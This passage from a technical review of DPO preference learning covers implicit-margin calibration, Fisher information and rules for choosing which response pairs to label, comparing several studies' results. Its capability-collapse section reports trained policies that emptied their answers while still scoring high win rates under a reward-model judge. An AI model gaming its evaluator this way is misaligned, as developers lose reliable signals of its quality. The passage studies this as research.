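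It is hard to measure the size of a strong preference from choices alone. If the true margin between two responses is 5, labellers pick the worse one about once in 150 judgements, so it takes hundreds of labels to distinguish this pair from one with an even larger margin. Accurate ratings give the size of the margin directly. In the known guarantees for methods that learn only from choices, including DPO, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove a guarantee for ML-RDPO that avoids this growth when the ratings are accurate. It is conjectured, but not proved, that no method can avoid this growth using only choices from a fixed dataset.

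They tested the methods on UltraFeedback with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six comparisons and was second or third in the rest. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO's results hardly changed at a $\beta_1$ of 0.1 but worsened quickly at 0.025. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings. Ratings are harder to collect than choices and often noisier, so this remedy reduces the problem in the loss but makes labelling more expensive.

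### Do the new losses make the probabilities correct?

The main experiments in *Cal-DPO* and in Viano and colleagues' paper measure win rates, benchmark scores and rewards, but they don't compare the implicit preference probabilities with how often labellers agree. A better policy is not evidence that these probabilities have improved, because a loss can improve the responses while giving every training pair the same margin.

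*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports answer-quality scores and a lower calibration error on six datasets for its own variant, confusingly named Calibrated DPO. However, the paper studies a model's confidence in its own answers, not the implicit margin between two responses. The simplest way to compare the losses would be to train one model with each loss, fit a temperature to each model on the same held-out labels, and then measure each model's remaining calibration error and how well its certainty separates right rankings from wrong ones.

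### Unfamiliar responses

All these remedies learn from labelled pairs, so they do little to correct overconfidence on responses unlike those in the data. In Razin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the implicit reward ranked 97% of pairs correctly on a familiar set of problems but only about half on another. A temperature fitted on the first set would bring average confidence there close to 97%, but it would not ensure that confidence fell to about 50% on the second. If the model ranks most new pairs wrongly, as it did with the paraphrased expressions of agreement, no positive temperature can correct the rankings, and the best available choice is one so high that every probability is close to 50%.

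Training toward a finite target margin doesn't prevent overconfidence on new pairs, because the target applies only to the training pairs. The margin of a new pair depends on how training changed the probabilities of the words in its responses. If one of those responses is long, the margin can be well beyond the target and favour the worse response. Held-out labels on the new kind of response would reveal the error, but a developer still deciding which pairs to label doesn't have them yet. Finding such pairs in advance requires a signal other than the size of one model's margin, such as disagreement within an ensemble of models.

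## Are confident or uncertain comparisons worth more to label?

A developer who has ranked unlabelled pairs by margin must still decide whether to label those with the largest or smallest margins first. Muldrew and colleagues start with the largest, because they expect the model to learn most from pairs it has ranked confidently but wrongly. The classical rule in active learning is to start with the smallest. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this uncertainty sampling and describes it as choosing the pairs on which the reward model is least confident.

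### The DPO gradient

Muldrew and colleagues base their rule on the way DPO updates the policy. Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,v\,\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

$$v=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The vector $v$ is the gradient difference, the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight $w$ is the probability the model assigned to the opposite label. If the model favours response A with a margin of 3, the weight is 0.05 when the labeller picks A and 0.95 when the labeller picks B. At this margin, a label that contradicts the model has about twenty times as much effect as one that confirms it.

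This is true of DPO's loss, but not of preference learning in general. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) proposes a different loss that weights each comparison by the product of the two preference probabilities, whichever response wins. With a margin of 3, that weight is about 0.05 for either label, so even a label that contradicts the model's confident prediction would hardly change the model.

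### The average weight before the label is known

A developer has to choose a pair before knowing whether its label will contradict the model. What matters is therefore the average weight over the possible labels, which Muldrew and colleagues do not calculate. The calculation here is not taken from their paper. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a labeller prefers response A, and $q$ the true probability. The weight is $1-p$ if the labeller picks A and $p$ if the labeller picks B, so the average is

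$$\bar w=q(1-p)+(1-q)p=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

| Model's probability for A | $q$ equal to $p$ | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A near-tie always has an average weight of one half. A pair in which the model gives A a 0.95 probability of being preferred has an average weight of 0.095 if the model is calibrated. If labellers actually prefer A only 80% of the time, the model is badly overconfident, but the average weight rises only to 0.23, less than half that of a near-tie. By this measure, the confident pair is worth more to label than a near-tie only if labellers prefer A less than half the time, meaning the model is wrong more often than right.

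The implicit rewards that Razin and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested were rarely that bad. Those trained on one set of mathematics problems were close to 50% accurate on another, so confident pairs and near-ties would have had about the same average weight. Confident pairs would have had a clear advantage only on the paraphrased expressions of agreement.

Muldrew and colleagues make their claim about early fine-tuning, when the implicit reward is "still likely to be wrong often". But the margins are also small at that stage. If the largest preference probability in the pool is 0.55 and labellers agree with the model 60% of the time, the average weight is 0.49, almost the same as for a near-tie. By the time the model gives many pairs a probability of 0.95, it can usually rank most of them correctly. Muldrew and colleagues also propose combining certainty with a second criterion that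 favours prompts to which the model's responses vary widely, because they expect more ranking errors there. Adding this criterion would help if the model then ranked fewer than half of the selected pairs correctly.

Their training procedure weakens the argument further. In each round they reset the policy to its original parameters and retrain it on all the labels so far. Just after the reset, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whatever its margin was when the acquisition rule selected it. A confident error regains a large weight only if the other labels lead the new policy to make the same mistake.

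### Large updates can cancel out

The average weight measures the size of the updates but ignores their direction. A label for A moves the policy towards A with weight $1-p$, and a label for B moves it towards B with weight $p$. Over many similar pairs, the net weight towards A is

$$q(1-p)-(1-q)p=q-p$$

If labellers are evenly split on a near-tie, the net weight is zero, because half the labels push the policy one way and half push it back. If they instead prefer A 80% of the time, the net weight is 0.3. An overconfident pair with $p=0.95$ and $q=0.8$ has a net weight of $-0.15$, so its labels gradually reduce the margin without changing the ranking. The model can therefore learn more from overconfident pairs than from near-ties on which people are also divided.

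*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result about whole prompts. Preference variance measures how much the preference probabilities differ among pairs of responses to one prompt, and it sets an upper bound on the size of DPO's gradient for that prompt. If every pair of responses is a near-tie under the current policy, the gradient averaged over those pairs must be small, even though each label has a weight of about one half. Because this is only an upper bound, a prompt with high preference variance may still have a small gradient.

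### The size of the gradient difference

So far the calculation has treated the gradient difference $v$ as equal for all pairs, but it can vary a lot. If a pair's two responses are identical, its margin is exactly zero, so uncertainty sampling would label it first, but $v$ is also zero and the label would teach the model nothing. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out another source of variation, which is that the gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. This makes updates larger for responses to which the policy assigns low probability.

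Fisher information combines the preference probability and the gradient difference in one measure. It indicates how precisely a set of observations determines a model's parameters, and with enough data the variance of the best estimate is roughly its inverse. For a single DPO label, it is the average of the squared gradient when the model's probability is correct. The gradient is $\beta(1-p)v$ with probability $p$ and $-\beta pv$ with probability $1-p$, so for a model with one parameter,

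$$\mathcal{I}=\beta^2v^2\big[p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2\big]=\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,v^2$$

With many parameters, the matrix $vv^\top$ replaces $v^2$. The table shows how much larger a confident pair's gradient difference must be for its label to carry as much information as a near-tie's label.

| Preference probability | $p(1-p)$ | Squared difference needed | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
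| 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25 times | 5 times |

Fisher information multiplies $p(1-p)$ by the squared gradient difference between the two responses, so a pair with a probability of 0.95 needs about 5.3 times the squared difference of a near-tie to be equally informative. A pair of very different responses could meet this condition if the responses in the near-tie are similar. The requirement is also lower if the model is overconfident. If the probability should be 0.80 instead of 0.95, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 and the squared difference needs to be only 1.6 times as large. Temperature scaling would correct this error, and it could also change which pairs rank as most informative because the ranking depends on both $p(1-p)$ and the gradient difference.

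Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same formula to explicit reward models, with the difference between the two responses' representations in place of $\beta v$. They compare a confident pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either. But they also want the two representations to be far apart, so they don't recommend choosing near-ties alone. They use D-optimal design, looking for the batch of pairs whose combined Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant. This favours pairs that are individually informative and differ from each other, because ten comparisons that all test the same quality leave the rest of the reward poorly determined.

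They tested eight acquisition rules, including the largest-margin and near-tie rules, on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and the new reward models used representations from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design and a version that also counts earlier labels were best at ranking responses and picking the best of 500. The other rules gave less stable results. In a two-dimensional example, the near-tie rule mostly compared points with similar rewards, while the largest-margin rule compared a few extreme points with many others. These experiments support combining both factors, but they didn't use DPO.

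Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, give the gradient difference a central role for DPO itself. They ask how far the trained policy falls short of the best one under the RLHF objective. Let $\Sigma_D$ be the average of $\beta^2vv^\top$ over the labelled pairs, and $I$ a matrix that measures how much each change in the parameters alters the policy. With $n$ labels, the shortfall is at most a constant times

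$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the inverse of $\Sigma_D$, ignoring directions that no comparison can determine. The trace is large if the labels say little about parameters that strongly affect the policy. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method of training on the same pairs could do much better on average. They assume that the policy can represent the true reward and that its candidate responses are not all near-duplicates.

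This criterion does not include the preference probability. Han and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which keep $p(1-p)$ within fixed limits, so their constants absorb it. A developer can also compute the criterion from the reference model before collecting any labels, when every implicit margin is zero. This makes it a possible way to choose the first batch.

In one experiment, they used their criterion to choose 175 comparisons from 1,000 film-review prompts and trained GPT-2 Large on them with DPO. The resulting policies achieved a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than policies trained on the first 175 comparisons. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 picked the trained model's responses over the dataset's chosen ones more often when the criterion had selected the training pairs than when they were selected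 arbitrarily. They did not compare the criterion with either margin rule in these language-model experiments.

### Do noisy labels count against near-ties?

Labellers agree less often about similar responses, as Rafailov and colleagues found with Reddit summaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that labels may become noisy and expensive if the pairs are too similar. Fisher information already accounts for the disagreement predicted by the Bradley-Terry model, so that disagreement alone is not a reason to prefer confident pairs. Labels on a near-tie vary the most, but their frequencies also respond most strongly to a small change in the margin, and the second effect outweighs the first.

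Mistakes unrelated to the margin have a different effect. Suppose labellers accidentally reverse 10% of their choices. The same kind of calculation shows the factor falling from 0.25 to 0.16 for a near-tie, and from 0.0475 to 0.012 for a pair with a probability of 0.95. At the same gradient difference, the near-tie is now about 13 times as informative as the confident pair, up from 5.3 times. On the confident pair, 14% of labels would go against the model, and about two thirds of those would be accidents. DPO would still give each label that goes against the model a weight of 0.95. Random mistakes therefore weaken the case for looking for confident errors.

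Confident pairs are worth more to label only if labellers find near-ties unusually hard to judge. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this difficulty by multiplying the true margin by a number $a$ that represents the labeller's attention. The information a label gives about the margin is then proportional to $a^2$, so halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed. If a confident pair with a probability of 0.95 receives full attention ($a = 1$), a near-tie with the same gradient difference carries less information than that pair when its own $a$ is below about 0.44.

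A labeller may also have no preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding pairs judged as ties to ordinary DPO training made models worse at translation and summarisation. Variants of DPO with a separate outcome for ties avoided this. A developer who labels many near-ties should therefore let labellers answer "no preference" and use a loss that accounts for ties.

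### Two reasons for a near-tie

A near-tie can occur because the model has not learned what distinguishes the two responses, or because it has correctly learned that they are equally good, in which case the label is noisy. Before DPO begins, every pair is a near-tie because the model has not yet learned from the preference labels. As training continues and the model learns the clear differences, a growing share of the remaining near-ties will probably be between equally good responses, so uncertainty sampling may become less useful.

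The average weight is no better than the margin at separating the two cases, because it is one half for both. The net weight differs, at zero if labellers are evenly split and 0.4 if they prefer A 90% of the time, but computing it requires knowing how often labellers prefer A, which is what the developer is paying to learn.

Even repeated labels may not show which response is better. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hard to see. For example, one response might be fluent but subtly misleading, and labellers in a hurry might split evenly between it and a much better one. Training on those labels would teach the model to rate the two as equally good, and collecting more labels in the same way would only increase its confidence in that rating.

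Xing suggests recording how long labellers take, and tests the idea on data from a visual task. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time in a single trial contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choice itself. Even 0.035 bits is very little, and judging angles is much simpler than judging long answers, so the benefit for preference labelling is uncertain.

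### A rule for the near-ties that matter

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a more precise case for labelling near-ties. They aim to rank every pair in a pool correctly, with high probability and as few labels as possible, so they estimate a confidence interval for each margin. If the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the ranking is settled, even if the size of the margin is still very uncertain. If the interval includes zero, the pair needs more labels.

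An invented example shows how this differs from simpler rules. The width here is the distance from the estimated margin to either end of the interval.

| Pair | Estimated margin | Width | Interval | Width minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax advice | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Poems | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Medical advice | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 to 2.8 | 1.2 |

Muldrew and colleagues' rule would choose the tax pair because it has the largest margin, and so would a rule that chooses the widest interval. But the ranking of the tax answers is already settled. Uncertainty sampling would choose the poems, although there is already fairly good evidence that they are close in quality. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the absolute margin from the width and chooses the medical pair, whose ranking is furthest from being settled. This rule favours near-ties with wide intervals,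 and gives a real tie lower priority as labels narrow its interval.

They derive this approach from an ideal allocation of labels. Let $z$ be the feature vector of a pair, $z^\top\theta^*$ its true margin, and $\lambda_z$ the share of labels that it receives. The ideal allocation solves

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|},\qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_z\lambda_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$$

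The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated margin, and $H(\lambda)$ is the Fisher information per label. Because this error is divided by the true margin, near-ties require more precise estimates. However, not all the labels need to go to near-ties, because labels on other pairs with related features also reduce the error in the near-ties' estimated margins.

The true margins are unknown, so Zhao and Jun's first algorithm estimates them in rounds. In each round, it sets aside pairs whose estimated margins are clearly different from zero, then uses a smaller threshold in the next. Finally, it collects a fresh label for every comparison made in the main rounds, because the confidence bound does not hold for labels chosen in response to earlier ones. Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in the number of labels needed is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors, where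 $\rho^*$ is the square of the smallest achievable ratio in the formula above. They also prove a lower bound for any method that achieves the same reliability. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, $\rho^*$ is at most 2.8 times the lower bound if no true margin exceeds 3, and at most 51 times if none exceeds 6.

The guarantee requires every true margin to be nonzero. Halving the margin of the hardest pair can quadruple the number of labels, and an exact tie would require an unlimited number. The greedy rule is simpler and can stop when the budget runs out. Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule needs roughly $d+1/\epsilon^2$ labels in a special case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small margin $\epsilon$ and the others have margins of 1. A rule based only on width needs about $d/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, the greedy rule needs about 200 labels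 and the width-only rule about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They tested the greedy rule on HH-RLHF with an explicit reward model, a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each rule selected 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. Reward models trained on the greedy rule's selections were consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than those trained using five alternatives, including random choice, uncertainty sampling and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually almost caught up. The greedy rule's reward models were also better at picking the best of eight responses, as scored by two other reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

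A test of the first algorithm on artificial data exposed a serious weakness in plain uncertainty sampling. The pool had 60 pairs with large margins and 40 with very small ones, and the small-margin pairs all shared one unusual feature. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting those 40 pairs, so the labels gave little information about the features of the others. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer rankings than any other method, and Zhao and Jun's algorithm had settled the most. Real datasets rarely have hundreds of labels per pair, but the same problem could occur whenever a group of near-ties shares features that other pairs lack.

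None of these tests used DPO or included the largest-margin rule. To apply the greedy rule to an implicit reward, a developer would need a confidence interval for each margin, which a single DPO policy does not provide.

The aim of ranking every pair correctly is also debatable. If the true margin is 0.05, choosing the worse response loses only 0.05 in reward, so the method can use most of its labels on the errors that lose the least reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model needs to do more than identify the best response. A model that correctly ranks the best of three responses first may still misorder the other two, which would affect a policy that learns from all three. They leave open how much ranking accuracy improves the final policy.

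## Does choosing comparisons by implicit margin beat choosing at random?

Judged by average weight, near-ties are worth more to label than confident pairs, unless the model is wrong about most of its confident pairs. That calculation covers only part of what happens in training, so experiments are needed to tell whether the largest-margin rule saves labels. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) found that it did for two small models on two narrow tasks. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on broader tasks and found no consistent gain over random choice.

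### The selection loop

In each round, Muldrew and colleagues sample 4,000 prompts for film reviews or 2,048 for Reddit summaries, and the latest policy writes two responses to each. They send the 128 pairs with the highest preference certainty to the labeller, then reset the policy and retrain it on all the labels so far.

The labeller therefore sees about 3% of the review pairs and 6% of the summary pairs. The random baseline uses 128 randomly chosen pairs per round and is otherwise the same.

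Resetting the policy makes it easier to attribute differences between the final models to the choice of labels. It also takes a lot of compute, because every round repeats 50 passes through the data for reviews and 70 for summaries. Muldrew and colleagues accept this because they assume that labels cost more than retraining.

### Entropy and the hybrid rule

They also tried choosing prompts by predictive entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses:

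$$H(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\approx-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(n)}\mid x)$$

Computing the average exactly would require every possible response, so they estimate it from $N=8$ sampled responses. If the policy had four equally likely responses to a prompt, each would have a log-probability of $-1.39$ and the entropy would be 1.39. With 1,000 equally likely responses, the entropy would be 6.9. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, prompts that call for long responses tend to have higher entropy.

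Unlike the implicit margin, entropy can distinguish prompts before DPO begins, because it uses neither the reference model nor any labels. But it measures only how varied the responses are, and a prompt can have many likely responses that labellers would find equally good.

The hybrid rule first draws a larger sample of prompts and keeps those with the highest entropy. It then generates a pair of responses for each prompt and labels the 128 pairs with the largest margins, where the model is most certain. The entropy step is meant to raise the share of confident pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

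The entropy step needs a lot of computation. For summaries, the rule starts by sampling eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts, a total of 65,536 responses for 128 labels. For reviews, the paper gives a starting sample of 32,000 prompts, but the training set has only 24,895, so at least one of the published settings must be wrong.

### Results on film reviews and Reddit summaries

In the review task, the policy receives the first 8 to 16 tokens of a film review and has to continue it positively. For this task, Muldrew and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews. For Reddit summaries, they used a Pythia model with 805 million parameters. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also judged the final policies on 1,024 test prompts. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged over nine random seeds, against the initial model for reviews and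 against a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
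| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The rules performed about equally in the first round, as expected when every margin is zero. After that, certainty had a higher win rate than random choice at every stage. On reviews, its lead peaked at 6 points with 256 labels and shrank to 2 points as both win rates approached 90%. On summaries, its lead grew from 1 point to 4. The standard errors range from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the 1-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the 6-point lead is more than six times its standard error.

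The saving in labels was modest, at about a quarter to a third. On summaries, 384 labels chosen by certainty produced a better policy than 512 random ones. On reviews, 512 chosen labels did nearly as well as 768 random ones.

Choosing by entropy alone was no better than choosing at random on reviews and slightly better on summaries. Adding entropy to certainty gained 2 points on reviews at 512 and 768 labels but made no consistent difference on summaries. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend certainty alone, which is simpler and needs less computation.

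They also ran a lower-compute experiment on reviews, never resetting the policy and taking a single gradient step on each new batch. Over three seeds, choosing by certainty again clearly beat choosing at random, though they describe this result as preliminary.

### Confident errors among the selected pairs

Muldrew and colleagues then checked whether their rule finds pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly. For each batch of labelled pairs, they plotted a histogram of the implicit preference probability the model had given to the response GPT-4 chose. Values near 1 are confident correct predictions, and values near 0 are confident mistakes. Random choice produced a fairly even spread. Choosing by certainty produced many confident mistakes, which the researchers credit for the policy's improvement.

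Even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes, so the histograms don't show that the model was overconfident. Each histogram covers 1,152 pairs (nine batches of 128). A calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 in every pair would still rank about 115 of them wrongly. Selecting only confident pairs will turn up more of these confident mistakes than selecting at random, however well calibrated the model is.

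Comparing opposite bars in the same histograms could test calibration, though Muldrew and colleagues don't do this. In a calibrated model, the bar at 0.1 should be one ninth as tall as the bar at 0.9, because at 90% confidence the model should be wrong once for every nine times it is right. A taller bar at 0.1 would mean overconfidence. Selecting pairs by certainty doesn't bias this test, because it changes only the number of pairs at each level of confidence.

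It is also unclear whether the confident mistakes caused the improvement. Choosing by certainty also selects many pairs that the model ranks correctly, and these may have clearer differences between responses and more reliable labels. Training on the selected pairs without the confident mistakes would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not try this.

A developer who already has labels can look for the policy's mistakes directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do this in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, where an explicit reward model supplies the labels. They score each pair by $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which is high if the policy is more likely to write the rejected response. Their method favours groups of prompts whose sampled pairs have high scores. They report that it matches the accuracy of training on all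 the data with a third of the computation. But the score requires the label, so a developer can't use it to choose which pairs to send to a human labeller.

### The test with newer models

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with online DPO, in which the policy keeps training on new pairs of its own responses without being reset. The data came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each task. Before online DPO, they trained each model for one epoch on the chosen responses in its dataset. They used the resulting model both as the reference model and as the opponent for measuring win rates.

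Their selection rule is a version of the hybrid rule. The policy generates several responses to each prompt. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then selects the pairs with the largest implicit margins for labelling. They call it "uncertainty-based", which fits the entropy step, but the second step selects the most certain pairs.

In each experiment, the same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the final policy. Three judges were explicit reward models. One, based on DeBERTa, was deliberately weak. Beaver-7B specialises in safety, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a strong general model. The other three judges were GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

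The paper reports 27 combinations of task, model and judge, each with three random seeds. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and choosing by implicit margin in 10. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. Random choice was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows their win rates in per cent.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Selected |
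|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that selection offers little or no benefit, but with the GPT-5 judges it did worse than choosing at random. When GPT-5 itself was the judge, the policy trained on selected pairs won only 49% of comparisons with its starting point, so training brought no measurable improvement. The policy trained on random pairs won 54.7%, and the results varied by less than a percentage point between seeds.

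Selection also took about 20 times as long. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it, because the selection rule has to generate and score extra responses. At an assumed GPU price of $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, possibly less than one careful human judgement. The extra computation would be worth paying for if selection reduced the number of labels needed, but it did not do so consistently in these experiments.

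### Capability collapse

A policy can win more comparisons while losing its general abilities, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When they trained Gemma-2B with Beaver-7B as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and to zero after 500. By then, the policy gave an empty answer to all 16 prompts they checked, yet its win rate according to Beaver-7B was above 70%. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with the DeBERTa judge answered with a remark about an election.

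Selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from this on the harmlessness task. With the Beaver judge, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average under random choice but rose by 0.1 under selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce variance when training is fragile. They say the benefit is much smaller for stronger models, but their results for Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge show nearly as large an effect. The table lists every combination in which either method lost more than 6 points on average.

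| Task | Policy | Judge | Change with random choice | Change with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
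| UltraFeedback | Gemma-2B | Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

On UltraFeedback, selection did not prevent several collapses, and in one case only the selected runs lost accuracy. The large average losses all have standard deviations of 14 to 19 points across three seeds, as would happen if one run in each group lost 26 to 31 points and the other two lost far less. If so, six of the 81 random runs collapsed, compared with three of the 81 selected ones. That difference could easily be chance, and according to the paper's abstract, selection did not significantly reduce collapse or variance.

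### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that neither directly contradicts the other.

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | GPT-2 and Pythia, about 0.8 billion parameters | Four newer models, 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Tasks | Positive film reviews, Reddit summaries | Harmlessness, helpfulness, general instructions |
| Selection rule | Certainty alone, and the hybrid rule | Hybrid rule only |
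| Candidate pool | One pair for each of 2,048 or 4,000 prompts | Pairs from several responses per prompt |
| Training | Reset and retrain on all labels | Continue training on new labels |
| Labels per run | Up to 768 | Probably about 10,000 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |
| Seeds | 9 | 3 |

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. First, newer models have already learned most of what they need in pretraining, so any reasonable set of labels may be enough to adjust their behaviour. Second, the responses a policy generates during online training may already be informative, so careful selection adds little. The second explanation can't account for the disagreement by itself, because Muldrew and colleagues also used responses from the latest policy.

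The strength of the pretrained model is a plausible cause, but neither study tested this by comparing old and new models in the same setup. The tasks changed along with the models. A positive film review mainly needs the right sentiment, so a few hundred well-chosen pairs might teach a model most of what GPT-4's judgements depended on. Responses to general instructions are judged on many qualities, and pairs with large margins may cover only some of them.

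The number of labels could matter too. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps on batches of 64 pairs and list four updates per sample, which suggests about 10,000 labels per run. In the film-review experiment, the gap between selection and random choice had almost closed by 768 labels, so selection might have helped early in the newer experiments without affecting the final results. On Reddit summaries, however, selection's lead was still growing when the labels ran out.

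Random choice did best under the strongest judges, so weak judges don't explain the disagreement. The entropy step is also an unlikely cause, because the hybrid rule did about as well as certainty alone in the older experiments.

Resetting the policy could have a larger effect. In online training, many of the selected labels may hardly change the policy, because they match its confident predictions. After a reset, the new policy trains on the same labels from the beginning, and they count as much as any others. A rule that mostly selects confident, correctly ranked pairs could therefore work well with resets and badly without them.

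If so, selecting confident pairs in online training would resemble lowering the learning rate, with smaller gains in win rate but less risk of collapse. The harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini fit this pattern, since selection led to lower win rates for all three models but slightly better benchmark accuracy. The results with the DeBERTa judge fit less well, because the selected policies reached win rates of about 97%, which must have taken large changes. The older experiment, when run without resets, is also evidence against this explanation, since selection still beat random choice, but it covered only one easy task with three seeds. Comparing selection with random choice at several learning rates would be a better test.

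Online training may also change what a large margin means. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which ranks pairs for annotation by their DPO margins, suggests that the margin may partly reflect how far the policy has shifted from the reference model. After hundreds of steps with a fixed reference model, the rule might favour responses whose probabilities have drifted the most, whether or not their labels would be useful, though neither experiment tested this.

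Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and that methods that look for diverse examples might do better. They also note that their data contained no programming or long reasoning tasks and that they did not control prompt difficulty. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they leave open whether models with 70 billion or more would behave the same way.

### A baseline that reverses the rule

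Later papers don't always keep the original rule. Liu and colleagues describe a successor, divAPO, which still favours high certainty but scores prompts and responses together. *ActiveDPO* (2025) uses a similar loop with a different selection criterion. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) reverse the rule in their "preference certainty" baseline. They cite Muldrew and colleagues and compute the same absolute margin, but according to the appendix they label the pairs with the lowest margins.

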